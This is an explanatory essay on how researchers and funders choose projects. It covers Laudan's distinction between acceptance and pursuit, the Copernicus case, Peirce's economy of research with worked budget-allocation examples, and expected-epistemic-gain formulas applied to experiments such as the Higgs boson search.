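# Choosing research projects by expected epistemic gain and cost

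## Deciding what to work on and deciding what to believe

Research projects compete for limited money, equipment and working time. A chemist choosing a problem for the next two years, or a funding agency choosing forty proposals out of four hundred, has to decide before knowing which projects would succeed. Philosophers of science study the grounds for such choices under the term pursuit-worthiness, which means how far an idea or a project deserves effort. One approach, which goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, treats research as an investment and weighs the knowledge a project is likely to yield against the resources it will use.

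For a long time, many philosophers left the question of how scientists choose what to work on to others. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. He held that only justification was a subject for philosophy. Fischer (2026) observes in *Scientific Promise* that the choice of what to work on fits neither context. People make that choice before they have most of the evidence, yet their reasons for it can still be better or worse.

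### Acceptance and pursuit

The usual vocabulary comes from the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan, whose book *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or as well enough supported to rely on, for instance when designing an instrument or deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer. Pursuing a theory means working on it, such as by stating it more exactly, drawing out its consequences, applying it to new cases or testing it. A scientist can pursue a theory without believing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, mention Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which grossly distorts the societies it represents. Researchers know the model is false in this sense but still think it worth exploring.

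Laudan was the first to discuss the distinction in print under these names, according to Nyrup, whose doctoral thesis traces its history, though Laudan and a colleague, Philip Quinn, seem to have had the idea by 1973. In 1976 Ernan McMullin drew nearly the same distinction, between what he called epistemic and heuristic appraisal. McMullin also saw that a theory can do well on either one and badly on the other. The untested suggestions that give researchers plenty to do also weaken a theory's claim to belief, and a thoroughly established theory may have little left to offer them.

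The reasons for working on a theory also differ from the reasons for believing it. An analogy with a better-known system is poor evidence that a theory is true, but it may be a good reason to spend a year on the theory. Nobody can comfortably accept two contradictory theories, but Laudan saw nothing wrong with a scientist who alternates between working on one and working on the other.

The distinction arose from a puzzle that Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan (1989), in *Dominance and the disunity of method*, call the problem of innovation. If scientists ought to work only with theories that the evidence supports well, then nobody ought to work with a new theory, because nobody has yet tested it much or worked out what it implies for most of the phenomena its older rival covers. But a theory gains support only when people work on it, so the new theory would never gain any. Every established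 theory was once new, so scientists who had always followed this rule would never have acquired the theories it now recommends.

Laudan's distinction lets the standard for accepting a theory stay as strict as anyone likes, because a different standard governs what to work on. We therefore don't have to conclude that science advances only when scientists act against good reasons, or lower the standard for acceptance until half-formed theories pass. Replying to critics in *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) readily admitted that the whole point was to have both a strict standard for acceptance and good reasons to work on theories that don't yet meet it.

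Somebody then has to say what the other standard is, and Laudan's own candidate ran into trouble. He proposed that scientists accept the theory that has solved the most problems, with due weight for the important ones, and pursue the theory that is currently solving new problems fastest. Fischer objects that a theory has a rate of progress only once people are already working on it. A high rate may give a second wave of researchers a reason to join. It gives the first person none. (Paul Feyerabend went further and doubted that anyone could know a theory's promise without doing the research.)

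### Why Copernicus went to work

In the classic case, the first person was Nicolaus Copernicus. Astronomers of the early sixteenth century used versions of Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and planets circle a stationary Earth. The system matched the observed positions of the planets using epicycles, which are small circles riding on larger ones; eccentrics, which are circles not centred on the Earth; and equants, which are off-centre points from which a planet's motion looks uniform.

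Thomas Kuhn explained the later split between followers of Ptolemy and followers of Copernicus by differences in how astronomers interpreted and weighed shared values, such as simplicity and accuracy. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, replies that this cannot fully explain Copernicus's own departure from the Ptolemaic system. When Copernicus began, he had no worked-out Sun-centred theory to prefer, and even by his own standards that system was probably the most successful available.

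In the preface to *De Revolutionibus* (1543), Copernicus complained that Earth-centred astronomy had lost its old elegance because accuracy required so much machinery, so a Ptolemaic system could be simple or accurate but not both. But a person can dislike the best available theory and keep mending it. Lichtenstein argues that before the complaint could lead Copernicus to try something else, he also had to make two judgements about what further work would bring: that more mending was unlikely to make the Ptolemaic system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different conception.

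Lichtenstein infers them because the departure would otherwise make little sense, but such an inference is only as good as one's ability to think of other explanations. The behaviour of other astronomers after 1543 is stronger evidence. Many of them admired the way Copernicus had got rid of equants. Some of these admirers, including Tycho Brahe and a group at Wittenberg, began transferring his techniques to systems with the Earth at the centre. It was still an open question whether the mathematical gains required a moving Earth, and astronomers could admire the gains without answering it.

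People also agreed that the worst fault of Copernicus's theory was that it contradicted Aristotle's physics, which explained why stones fall by reference to a stationary central Earth. Some astronomers kept the Earth stationary at the center and borrowed what they could from Copernicus. Others, including Giordano Bruno and Galileo, tried to resolve the contradiction by working on theories of motion that would suit a moving Earth. So people who largely agreed about the merits and defects of the theory as it stood did quite different work.

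This counts against another answer to the problem of innovation. *Dominance and the disunity of method* proposes that scientists in the same field apply different standards, so a new theory can win some of them over early, and that consensus arrives when one theory comes out ahead by everyone's standards. That may be right about geophysics, the paper's example, but the sixteenth-century astronomers shared much of their assessment and still diverged.

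Belief is still relevant to deciding what to pursue. An astronomer who was nearly certain that the Earth stood still had a reason to expect less from Copernicus's programme, as Lichtenstein grants, but the decision whether to pursue it also depended on other things. Laudan judged that it was rational for the early Copernicans to work on the theory but unreasonable, on the evidence of the time, to accept it. He thought a sixteenth-century astronomer had better grounds for accepting Ptolemy's system or Brahe's.

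### Research as an investment under uncertainty

Copernicus spent decades on an idea that might have come to nothing. Duerr and Fischer propose to treat every decision about pursuit as a similar investment under uncertainty, weighing the knowledge a project is likely to produce against its probable cost. Their proposal requires anyone with a theory of pursuit-worthiness to say what the benefits and costs are, who judges them, and how to compare benefits with each other or with costs. They note that it does not by itself identify the good projects.

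They answer that the benefits lie in theories with qualities such as explanatory power and coherence, and that the costs are time, mental effort and materials. They think anyone with the scientific competence and enough impartiality may judge. In their view, judges compare benefits and costs by reasoned judgement, without a common unit, so competent judges can disagree.

Since nobody knows the outcome beforehand, the benefit has to enter as an expected value. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. Suppose a hypothesis has one chance in five of being true, and a year's work would settle the matter. Put the gain in knowledge at 20 units if the hypothesis turns out to be true and at 1 unit if it turns out to be false, since closing off a dead end is worth something. The expected gain is then

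0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 units.

A safer project, refining a theory that everyone accepts, also takes a year. It has a 90% chance of yielding 4 units and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected yield is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The risky project, at 4.8, is the better choice even though it will probably disappoint. That figure is roughly the average yield over a great many similar projects, and no single outcome is worth 4.8. The researcher who takes on the risky project should still not believe its hypothesis, which is four times as likely to be false as true. This low probability settles whether to accept the hypothesis but is only one factor in deciding whether to pursue it.

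The units are invented, and the choice between the projects depends on them. If a true hypothesis were worth less than 14 units instead of 20, the safe project would be the better choice.

### Worth of what, and for what

Calling something "worth pursuing" leaves open who should pursue it and for what goals. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, suggest specifying both with a formula: it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves the set of goals Z. Many apparent disagreements about promise arise because people have different X, Y or Z in mind.

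A judgement about a project can be comparative or absolute. The calculations above show that one project is better than another, but not whether either is worth a year's work. An absolute judgement needs a threshold, a level of promise that a project must reach regardless of its rivals. Duerr and Fischer consider the objection that all such judgements are really comparative, since a person who declines to pursue an idea will do something else with the time. They reply that an idea with costs and no epistemic benefit fails without any comparison. That is true, but hardly any proposal is that bad. An ordinary proposal has some benefit and some cost, and setting a threshold for it requires a view of what else the resources could do.

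When the budget is limited, ranking projects individually is not enough to decide which set of them to fund. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a funder choosing among three theories, two equally attractive and a third slightly less so. One of the top two would use the whole budget, while the other would leave enough to fund the third as well. The funder may then do best to back the cheaper of the top two together with the third.

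It also matters when a project is judged. Fischer distinguishes a project's worth as estimated beforehand from its worth as it appears afterwards. Luck affects the result, so the result does not show whether the choice was reasonable. Later success may still inform the next decision, such as whether to put more money into a programme with a good record. But heliocentrism's eventual victory is no evidence that Copernicus chose well. That victory has surely helped to make his case famous, while textbooks are less likely to mention astronomers who staked their careers on a fresh start and failed.

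Epistemic worth concerns only the improvement of knowledge and understanding, while practical worth, as Šešelja and colleagues use the term, also includes other aims, such as social or ethical ones. The development of nuclear weapons produced additional evidence for nuclear physics, but there are strong moral reasons to think it should not have gone ahead. Those reasons do not count against the physics, provided physicists can get their evidence some other way. The boundary between epistemic and practical worth is not sharp. Basic research on cancer, for example, may address purely theoretical questions even though the hope of a cure motivates the whole field. Feasibility sounds like a practical matter, but it also affects epistemic worth, because a project that nobody can carry out adds nothing to knowledge.

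Laudan was stricter about goals. The historian Robert Westman had suggested that Rheticus, an early Copernican, was looking for a father figure. Laudan answered that this might well be true, but that taking up a theory or a line of research to satisfy such a wish is cognitively irrational. Taken literally, that rule also makes a funder who backs vaccine research to save lives cognitively irrational. The formula from Šešelja and colleagues handles both cases better, because one first states the goals and then asks whether the pursuit serves them.

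People appraise different things: a theory, a question, an experiment, or a whole programme of research with its characteristic assumptions and methods, which Laudan called a research tradition. A judgment about one does not carry over to the others. For example, the question whether astronomy could do without equants was worth pursuing even for astronomers who thought little of the theory that the Earth moves. Appraisals of a question and of an experiment can differ even more. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, points out that a question can usually be investigated in several ways and that one facility, such as a particle collider, usually serves several questions, so the interest of a question does not show that a given machine is worth building. In the investment model, a project is any of these things together with the work somebody proposes to do on it, because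 only the work has a cost.

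## Peirce's economy of research

Peirce worked out an early version of the investment model while measuring gravity for the United States Coast Survey, which he joined in 1861. The Survey was the government's leading scientific agency, according to Physics Today's *Charles Sanders Peirce and the first absolute measurement standard*. Part of his job was to time the swings of pendulums at various places. A pendulum swings faster where gravity is stronger. Gravity changes with latitude by an amount that depends on how flattened the Earth is, so timings from many places reveal the planet's shape.

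The Survey could also find the Earth's shape by triangulation, measuring long arcs across its surface. Peirce argued for pendulums partly because of their cost. He thought they already measured the Earth's flattening at least as reliably as triangulation did, and for far less money.

Peirce set out the general theory behind such comparisons in the *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research*, a few pages published in one of the Survey's reports in 1879. The journal *Operations Research* reprinted it in 1967, and it is also in *Science and Philosophy*, the seventh volume of his collected papers. Peirce described the main problem as how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a given amount of money, time and energy.

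### The value and the cost of a smaller error

Peirce measured the progress of an investigation by how much it reduced the probable error, the size of error that a measurement has an even chance of exceeding. For normally distributed errors, this is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Peirce thought research without numbers has a similar inexactness and extended the term to cover it.

Peirce thought a smaller error was worth having because knowledge helps us calculate how to act, and people who are unsure do more than they need to as a precaution. For example, an engineer who knows the strength of a steel only roughly will use too much of it, so a better measurement saves steel. Peirce therefore valued a measurement at the amount of wasted effort it prevents, multiplied by the cost of that kind of effort.

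Let *r* be the probable error of the measurement, and let *a* stand for all the other sources of uncertainty about how much effort the job requires. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total uncertainty is proportional to √(a + r²). The value of a small reduction in *r*, per unit of reduction, is then

U(r) = h·r / √(a + r²),

where *h* is larger when mistakes in the matter are more expensive. If *r* is the main source of uncertainty, U is nearly constant and each equal reduction is worth about the same. If the other sources dominate, further reductions are worth less and less as *r* shrinks. The engineer gains almost nothing from a superb measurement of the steel if nobody knows how hard the wind will blow.

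Peirce expressed cost in terms of exactness, *s* = 1/*r*, where *r* is the error. The error of an average of *n* independent observations is proportional to 1/√*n*, so doubling the exactness takes four times as many observations. Total cost therefore grows with *s*², and the marginal cost of exactness is *V* = *k*·*s*, where *k* reflects the cost of observing. Peirce knew that real observations seldom fit this model exactly. They often share expenses, which makes extra exactness cheaper, and they often share errors, which makes it more expensive. He supposed that these effects balance in the long run but offered no evidence.

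He called the ratio of utility to cost for a small improvement its economic urgency. A small change *dr* in the error changes exactness by dr/r², so the urgency is

r² · U/V = (h/k) · r⁴ / √(a + r²).

The urgency of a question doubles if the value of its answer doubles or the cost of observations halves. Doubling the error *r* multiplies the urgency by between 8 and 16, since urgency grows roughly with the third power of *r* when *r* is large and with the fourth when it is small. Peirce concluded that our ignorance of a question has three to four times the importance of either the value of the answer or the cost of getting it. This is a strong argument for studying neglected subjects, but the exponents come from the assumption that people reduce ignorance by repeating independent observations, so they mean little where the obstacle is a missing instrument or idea.

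The same formulas imply diminishing returns. After the initial expenses, early improvements are cheap and valuable, but later ones cost more and are worth less. Peirce thought life follows the same pattern, "until we are glad to sleep in death." His example from science was the chemist William Hyde Wollaston, who made discoveries of the greatest importance with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's day could not match them.

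### Dividing a fixed budget

In modern notation, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts a funder spends on each study, and let B₁(x₁), B₂(x₂) and so on be the utility each study yields. The funder has a budget C and wants to make

B₁(x₁) + B₂(x₂) + … as large as possible, with x₁ + x₂ + … = C.

The marginal return on a study, written B′(x), is the extra gain from one more unit of spending on it. Suppose that the last dollar buys 5 units of utility in one study and 3 in another. Moving a dollar from the poorer study to the better one adds about 2 units and costs nothing. As long as the returns differ, the funder can make another such move, so at the best division there is none left to make:

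B₁′(x₁) = B₂′(x₂) = … = λ

for every study that receives money. The last unit of cost buys the same utility in all of them. A study that receives nothing must offer λ or less for its first dollar, or it would deserve some money too. The number λ is also what one more dollar of budget would be worth.

Peirce stated the condition as a set of equations in which the urgencies are equal and the costs add up to C. He also drew a diagram for the case of two studies. A horizontal line represents the whole budget, with spending on one study measured from the left end and spending on the other from the right. Each study has a curve showing how its urgency falls as spending on it rises, and the best division of the budget is the point on the line directly below where the curves cross.

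Suppose a laboratory wants to measure two quantities, A and B. Single observations have a standard deviation of 4 for A and 2 for B. Every observation costs the same, and the laboratory can afford 30. The variance of an average is the variance of one observation divided by the number of observations, so with n_A observations of A and n_B of B, the variances of the two averages sum to 16/n_A + 4/n_B. One more observation of A lowers this sum by about 16/n_A², and one more of B lowers it by about 4/n_B².

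| Observations of A | Observations of B | Summed variance | Marginal return on A | Marginal return on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 1.33 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 24 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.028 | 0.111 |

With an even split, another observation of A is four times as useful as another of B, so the laboratory should shift effort towards A until the marginal returns are equal, at 20 observations of A and 10 of B. These numbers are in proportion to the standard deviations. Observing A four times as often as B, in proportion to the variances, would overshoot and do no better than the even split. The saving from the best split is modest, since an even split could beat 1.20 with 17 observations of each.

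When prices differ, the laboratory has to compare returns per dollar. If observing A cost four times as much as observing B, the best plan would be to observe both equally often.

Peirce's practical example has the same structure. A reversible pendulum has a heavy end and a light end and can swing from either. Observers time it both ways to calculate gravity, and the calculation multiplies each period by the distance from the point of support to the pendulum's centre of mass. A timing error therefore affects the result more when the heavy end is down, because that distance is longer. Peirce asked how to divide a fixed amount of swinging time between the two positions. He found that, without certain disturbing influences, the time in each position should be proportional to the distance. If the centre of mass were three times as far from one support as from the other, the heavy end should be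 down for three-quarters of the time.

The rule depends on diminishing returns. If either of two telescopes would use up the whole budget, dividing the money evenly makes their marginal returns equal, at zero, but produces two unusable half-telescopes. Funders who must accept or reject whole projects need rules that compare total gain with total cost, as a ratio or a difference. Marginal returns can also mislead when progress comes in jumps. Peirce later remarked that the utility of small additions to knowledge follows a saw-shaped curve, and cited Lord Rayleigh's small improvement to the measured density of nitrogen. That correction was far more useful than its size suggested, because it led to the discovery of argon.

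Peirce also assumed that researchers want the truth. At the end of the Note, he observed that the economics are entirely different when the aim is personal distinction, and added drily that people who do that sort of investigation seem to understand this well enough. *Statistics as a Social Activity* quotes the remark in a discussion of published findings that other researchers have trouble replicating.

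### Studies that replace or complete one another

Peirce later returned to the subject, mostly without the calculus. In a passage that the website textlog posted as *Economy of Research* (2004), he turned the budget condition into a procedure. A researcher begins with the most remunerative study and continues until it is no more remunerative than starting another would be. The researcher then carries on both, at rates that keep them equally remunerative, until a third would be as remunerative, and so on.

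Suppose that the marginal returns on three studies start at 10, 7 and 4, and that each study's return falls by 1 with each unit of money spent on it. The first 3 units go to the best study, which brings its return down to 7. The next 6 are split equally between the best two, which brings both returns down to 4. Only a funder with more than 9 units to spend should start the third study. With 12 units, the amounts are 7, 4 and 1, and each study then returns 3 on the next unit.

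That calculation treats the studies as independent, but sometimes one kind of knowledge can replace another. Under Peirce's rule for such substitutes, each receives less investigation than it would alone, but the total investigation increases. His Note gives a more exact version for two methods of measuring the same quantity. Each method has an accidental error, which averages out over many observations, and a constant error, which does not.

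Peirce had found a constant error in his own work, one that repeating the measurements with the same equipment would not have removed. In 1875 he measured how far the standard tripod for gravity pendulums moved under the swinging weight, and found that the movement was enough to explain why two measurements of gravity at Berlin disagreed.

Suppose that a precise method has an accidental error with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough method has one with a standard deviation of 2. Each also has a constant error with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of the other's, and observations by either method cost the same. By the equal-return rule, the first 4 observations should all use the precise method, and after that some should use the rough one. Out of 16 observations, each method should get 8. Out of 40, the precise method should get 16 and the rough one 24, because averaging has by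 then removed most of the precise method's accidental error, so more observations would improve it little, while the rough method still has plenty of accidental error to average away. The best weighted mean of those 40 observations has a variance of about 0.18, compared with about 0.28 if all 40 had used the precise method.

Other studies are useful only in combination, such as measurements of the two periods of a reversible pendulum. Peirce held that this increases the investment in each, until the least profitable yields little or no further profit. His step-by-step procedure, which puts each dollar where it yields the most, can fail for such studies. If the gain is the product of the amounts spent on two studies, the first dollar spent on either one alone yields nothing. Funders have to appraise the two studies together, because a funder who looked only for the most profitable next dollar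 would never begin, even though spending $5 on each would yield a gain of 25.

In 1902 Peirce applied to the Carnegie Institution for money to write a long series of memoirs on logic. The Institution turned him down, but the application survives in several drafts. In *On the Justification of Abduction* and the memoirs he planned to follow it, Peirce advised a funder with unrestricted money. He said research should continue in fields that already have trained people, instruments and a working plant, for as long as those conditions last. New money should go mainly to new fields, which will probably be more profitable and stay profitable longer. This follows from the marginal rule, because existing equipment makes the next result in an old field cheap but doesn't make a second plant worth buying.

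Peirce applied the rule even when it counted against his own profession. Spreading existing knowledge helps science by producing more researchers and more wealth to pay them. He judged this so much more useful to science at the time than further research that research needed only one or two per cent of what the country spent on education. He admitted that all his personal sympathies were the other way. He reported no data for the percentage, and in the same memoir he described his economic laws as mere general tendencies with frequent exceptions.

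### Which hypothesis to test first

In the Carnegie drafts, Peirce also connected economy with abduction, his name for inference that introduces a hypothesis to explain some facts. He wrote that an abduction ends in a question, though many philosophers have understood it as inferring that the best explanation is true. Any hypothesis that explains the facts is admissible, and there are usually several, so the inquirer still has to choose one suitable for testing, a choice he considered a matter of economics.

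Peirce compared the inquirer to a whist player with three rounds left who doesn't know how the cards lie. If the player can win the odd trick only under one arrangement of the cards, he should lead as if they lay that way. Similarly, a scientist investigating a hypothesis has to be ready to act on it or drop it the next morning, even though, as a member of a community that will outlive him, he can wait five centuries before deciding whether it is acceptable. This is close to Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit, except that Peirce wanted the investigator to be ardent about the hypothesis while testing it, because he thought a mere sceptic would not do the experiment justice.

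In a 1901 essay on drawing history from ancient documents, Peirce listed three considerations for choosing a hypothesis to test: the cost of testing it, its value in itself, which is mainly its likelihood, and its bearing on other projects. He gave great weight to low cost. A hypothesis that is easy to refute may deserve to be tested first even when it is improbable, because refuting it leaves fewer hypotheses to consider. He mentioned the decipherment of cuneiform, in which scholars gained a good deal by quickly refuting one or two unlikely hypotheses.

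Testing a less likely explanation first can save time if it is quick to check. Suppose one explanation of a fault in an instrument has a 10% chance of being correct and takes a day to check, while a rival explanation has a 60% chance and takes 30 days. An investigator who starts with the one-day check, and stops on finding the fault, spends an average of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 days. Starting with the more likely explanation takes an average of 30 + 0.4 × 1 = 30.4 days.

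Peirce explained the bearing on other projects partly through the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it from yes-or-no answers. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, a little over a million, if each question divides the remaining possibilities about equally. A player who guesses at particular objects wastes nearly every turn. Peirce concluded that an inquirer should break a hypothesis into its smallest parts and risk only one at a time. In the Carnegie drafts he gave a mathematical example. Someone looking for the law that connects two quantities should first ask whether the formula has a constant term, then whether one quantity grows without limit as the other does, and then whether the two increase roughly in proportion, rather than start by fitting a long formula with many unknown coefficients.

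Other maxims in the drafts also concern expense. Peirce recommended hypotheses made of well-understood elements, since these bring fewer unforeseen complications, and told researchers to avoid questions on which facts are scanty and cannot be gathered. He also advised against investigating a phenomenon just because it is strange. He argued that we explain unknown things by analogy with known ones, so researchers should wait to study an isolated marvel until it is less isolated. Following this advice could delay discoveries, since some isolated marvels turn out to be the first sign of something important. Peirce presented all these maxims as theorems of logic, but the drafts do not contain the proofs.

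Daniel McKaughan argued in 2008 that Peirce's account of abduction was about which hypotheses deserve pursuit, and summed up Peirce's advice as giving priority to those that are easy, potentially interesting and informative to test. King, in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025), calls this advice very reasonable but notes that a hypothesis may meet only some of the conditions, or meet them to different degrees. Peirce's list doesn't specify how to weigh the conditions in such cases. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops Peirce's ideas into a family of formal decision models. He judges both the invention of hypotheses and the choice among them by whether the resulting hypotheses are worth pursuing.

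### Data or theories

Rescher (1976), in *Peirce and the Economy of Research*, argued that economics was central to Peirce's analysis of scientific method, and applied Peirce's ideas to problems in 1970s philosophy of science. The economist James Wible, who has written about Peirce since the 1990s, reads the Note more as a contribution to economics, an early mathematical model of how to select research projects. This reading fits the Note's use of utility functions and a fixed budget. The best support for Rescher's reading is in the Carnegie drafts, where Peirce reasoned that people can discover only what time would reveal anyway. Discovery therefore only makes knowledge available sooner, and the art of discovery is "purely a question of economics". On this view, a project that beats a rival laboratory by six months is worth only the benefit of having the answer for those six months.

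Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer (2026) dispute how philosophers of science have used Peirce. They trace the economy of research to his work as a government geoscientist and, as Fischer reports, argue that its target was data, not hypotheses or theories. The mathematics of the Note supports them. Its variables are the errors of results and the cost of reducing them, and Peirce assigns no probabilities to hypotheses. His detailed cases concern how to divide observations between methods and how to divide a pendulum's swinging time between positions.

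But the claim is too strong for Peirce's work as a whole. Much of the Carnegie material on economy is about which hypothesis to take up. Fischer quotes another passage in which Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" while verifying each one takes a great deal of time, energy and money. Even in the Note, he meant the general doctrine to cover research without numbers. Peirce seems to have begun with a theory about collecting data and then applied its general approach, though not its equations, to choosing among hypotheses.

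Duerr and Fischer have recently extended Peirce's economy of research to theories and other ideas. In *Pursuitworthy Experiments* (2026), Fischer applies it to experiments and counts new data, instruments, methods and the training of researchers among the gains.

Peirce was writing about measurement, which affects how much of his theory applies to other research. In the Note, utility and cost share a unit because a better measurement saves effort, and effort has a price. A theory of the early universe may save no one any effort. In later remarks, Peirce partly addressed this problem by arguing that knowledge is worth the trouble it saves in getting other knowledge, so even purely scientific knowledge has a money value relative to the rest. A table of gravity values can be priced this way if it saves the next surveyor a season in the field, but the method gives no price for knowledge that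 people want for its own sake. Peirce accepted that the value of knowledge is, in one sense, absolute.

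## Expected epistemic gain

To treat research with no practical payoff as an investment, one has to ask how much each possible result would add to knowledge and how probable each result is. Nyrup (2015), in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit*, built a formula of this kind for testing hypotheses. Fischer uses a more general version in *Scientific Promise*:

EEG(E) = p(O₁) · EG(O₁) + p(O₂) · EG(O₂) + … = Σ p(Oᵢ) · EG(Oᵢ).

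An experiment E has possible outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on. If somebody performs E, exactly one of them will occur, and p(Oᵢ) is the probability that it is Oᵢ. EG(Oᵢ) is the epistemic gain that Oᵢ would bring. The expected epistemic gain of E is the sum of p(Oᵢ) × EG(Oᵢ) over all the outcomes.

In Nyrup's account, the possible outcomes are that researchers accept the hypothesis, reject it or stay undecided. Fischer uses experimental results as the outcomes instead, because one experiment can test several hypotheses or search a wide range of possibilities for anything new. The probabilities are the degrees of belief of whoever judges the experiment beforehand, so two competent physicists can reach different totals. They can also disagree about what performing the experiment involves, such as how long a detector has to run before the search is complete.

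Neither philosopher expects anyone to calculate exact totals, and the sum leaves out results that nobody foresaw. But the formula still supports some comparisons. If two experiments have equally probable and equally valuable main results, the better experiment is the one we would learn more from if the main result did not appear.

### Existence and detection

The probability that a study will discover something is the probability that the thing exists multiplied by the probability that the study would detect it if it exists.

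Suppose that a particle exists with probability 0.4, and that a detector would find it, if it exists, with probability 0.5. The chance of a discovery is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If a discovery is worth 100 units and a null result is worth 5, the expected gain is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24 units.

Another study has a 50% chance of a result worth 40 units and a 50% chance of one worth 20, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 units. It is the better choice on this measure, although its best result is worth less than half as much as the discovery.

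Keeping the two probabilities separate helps because researchers can change only one of them. They cannot make the particle exist, but a better detector that found it 80% of the time would raise the expected gain from 24 to 35.4, more than the rival study's. When a study cannot be sensitive to every outcome, Fischer advises making it sensitive to those most likely to exist. This advice is right if the outcomes are equally valuable. Otherwise, the formula favours the outcomes with the highest product of probability and gain.

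A more sensitive detector also makes a null result more informative. If the detector finds the particle only half the time, a null result lowers the probability that the particle exists from 40% to 25%. If it finds the particle 95% of the time, a null result lowers that probability to about 3%. The simple calculation fixes the value of a null result at 5 units, but this value should rise with the detector's sensitivity.

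That calculation also ignores false alarms. Nyrup's formula allows for them by separating the cases in which the hypothesis H is true from those in which it is false:

expected value = Pr(H) · [Pr(accept | H) · V(accept, H) + Pr(reject | H) · V(reject, H)]
+ Pr(not-H) · [Pr(accept | not-H) · V(accept, not-H) + Pr(reject | not-H) · V(reject, not-H)].

V is the value of reaching a verdict in the given circumstances. It can be negative if the verdict is wrong, and Nyrup sets the value of staying undecided at zero. Suppose the original detector gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no particle, and announcing a nonexistent particle sets the field back by 50 units. The probability of a false alarm is then 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the expected gain falls from 24 to 22.35.

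Nyrup uses the formula to show that the more probable of two hypotheses is not always the better one to test. Suppose a whole field relies on some assumption, and a perfect test of it is available. Confirming the assumption would be worth 5 units, and refuting it 60. If the assumption has a probability of 0.9, the expected gain is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5. If its probability is 0.5, the expected gain is 32.5. A higher probability makes a test more attractive only when researchers would gain more from testing a true hypothesis than a false one.

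### Experiments that teach something whatever happens

Some experiments should yield an epistemic gain whatever their result. Fischer's simplest example is Isaac Newton's test of whether the rays in white sunlight are all alike. Newton sent a narrow beam through a prism, which spread it into a band of colours on a screen. A small part of the band passed through a hole in the screen, then through a second prism and onto a second screen. Newton could choose which colour went through the hole by turning the first prism. If all the rays were alike, the spot on the second screen should have stayed in place as he did this. It moved because the second prism bent some colours more than others, which showed that sunlight is a mixture of different rays.

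Either the rays are all alike or they are not, so one of the two hypotheses had to be true, and the apparatus could show which. An experiment that decides between two such hypotheses is called a crucial experiment, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. In the ideal case, the probabilities of the two verdicts add up to 1, so the experimenter is certain to get one of them. Real experiments rarely if ever meet this ideal, because inferring a verdict from a result requires further assumptions. Newton's inference, for example, assumes that the light strikes the second prism at the same angle each time, since a change of angle would also move the spot.

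Particle physicists had a similar assurance when they searched for the Higgs boson, but theirs came from a physical theory. The boson is part of a mechanism that theorists proposed in the 1960s to explain why the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, have mass. The Standard Model, the leading theory of elementary particles, includes this mechanism but does not predict the Higgs boson's mass, so physicists did not know at what energies to look for it.

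In 1977 Benjamin Lee, C. Quigg and H. B. Thacker calculated what happens when W bosons scatter off one another at high energy. Without a Higgs boson, the calculated probability of some of these events keeps growing with energy until it exceeds 1, which is impossible. They found that including a Higgs boson cancels this growth if the boson is lighter than about 1 TeV (a trillion electronvolts). So either there was a Higgs boson below that limit, or the weak force would begin to behave in new and complicated ways.

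The physicist Sally Dawson recalls in CERN's *Exploring the Higgs* (2022) that this paper led physicists to conclude that there was either a Higgs boson below about 800 GeV (0.8 TeV) or some new physics at a few TeV. The two colliders then planned, the Large Hadron Collider in Europe and the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, therefore "had to find something". Physicists call this kind of argument a no-lose theorem.

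Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, uses the formula for expected gain to explain why such an argument is persuasive. Let p be the probability of the hoped-for discovery, G₁ the gain from making it, and G₂ the gain from the only alternative. Then

EEG = p · G₁ + (1 − p) · G₂ = G₂ + p · (G₁ − G₂).

If G₁ and G₂ are both large and nearly equal, p hardly affects the expected gain. Suppose one physicist gives the discovery a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. If the discovery is worth 100 units (G₁) and the alternative result 80 (G₂), they expect gains of 98 and 84, and both can support the experiment. If the alternative result is worth only 5 units, they expect 90.5 and 24, and will probably disagree about whether to fund it.

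Physicists did disagree about the Higgs boson. In *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, Mättig and Stöltzner drew on questionnaires and interviews from shortly before and after the boson's discovery in 2012. They report that physicists had expected the Standard Model's version less than people sometimes assume.

A no-lose argument can fail if the experiment never reaches the conditions that the argument requires. Those conditions must concern how the machine runs, such as the energy and intensity of its collisions. If they included making a discovery, the argument would be trivially true.

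The theory behind the argument can also be wrong. The Higgs argument relied on unitarity, the principle that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, which is basic to quantum mechanics. In the 1980s physicists made similar arguments for supersymmetry, a theory that gives each known particle a heavier partner, but these relied on naturalness, the much less secure principle that a theory's parameters should not need extremely fine adjustment. The Large Hadron Collider has found no conclusive evidence of the partners. In response, physicists repeatedly changed how much fine adjustment they would tolerate. The null results therefore excluded some versions of supersymmetry but did not clearly refute it, which made them less informative than the argument had suggested.

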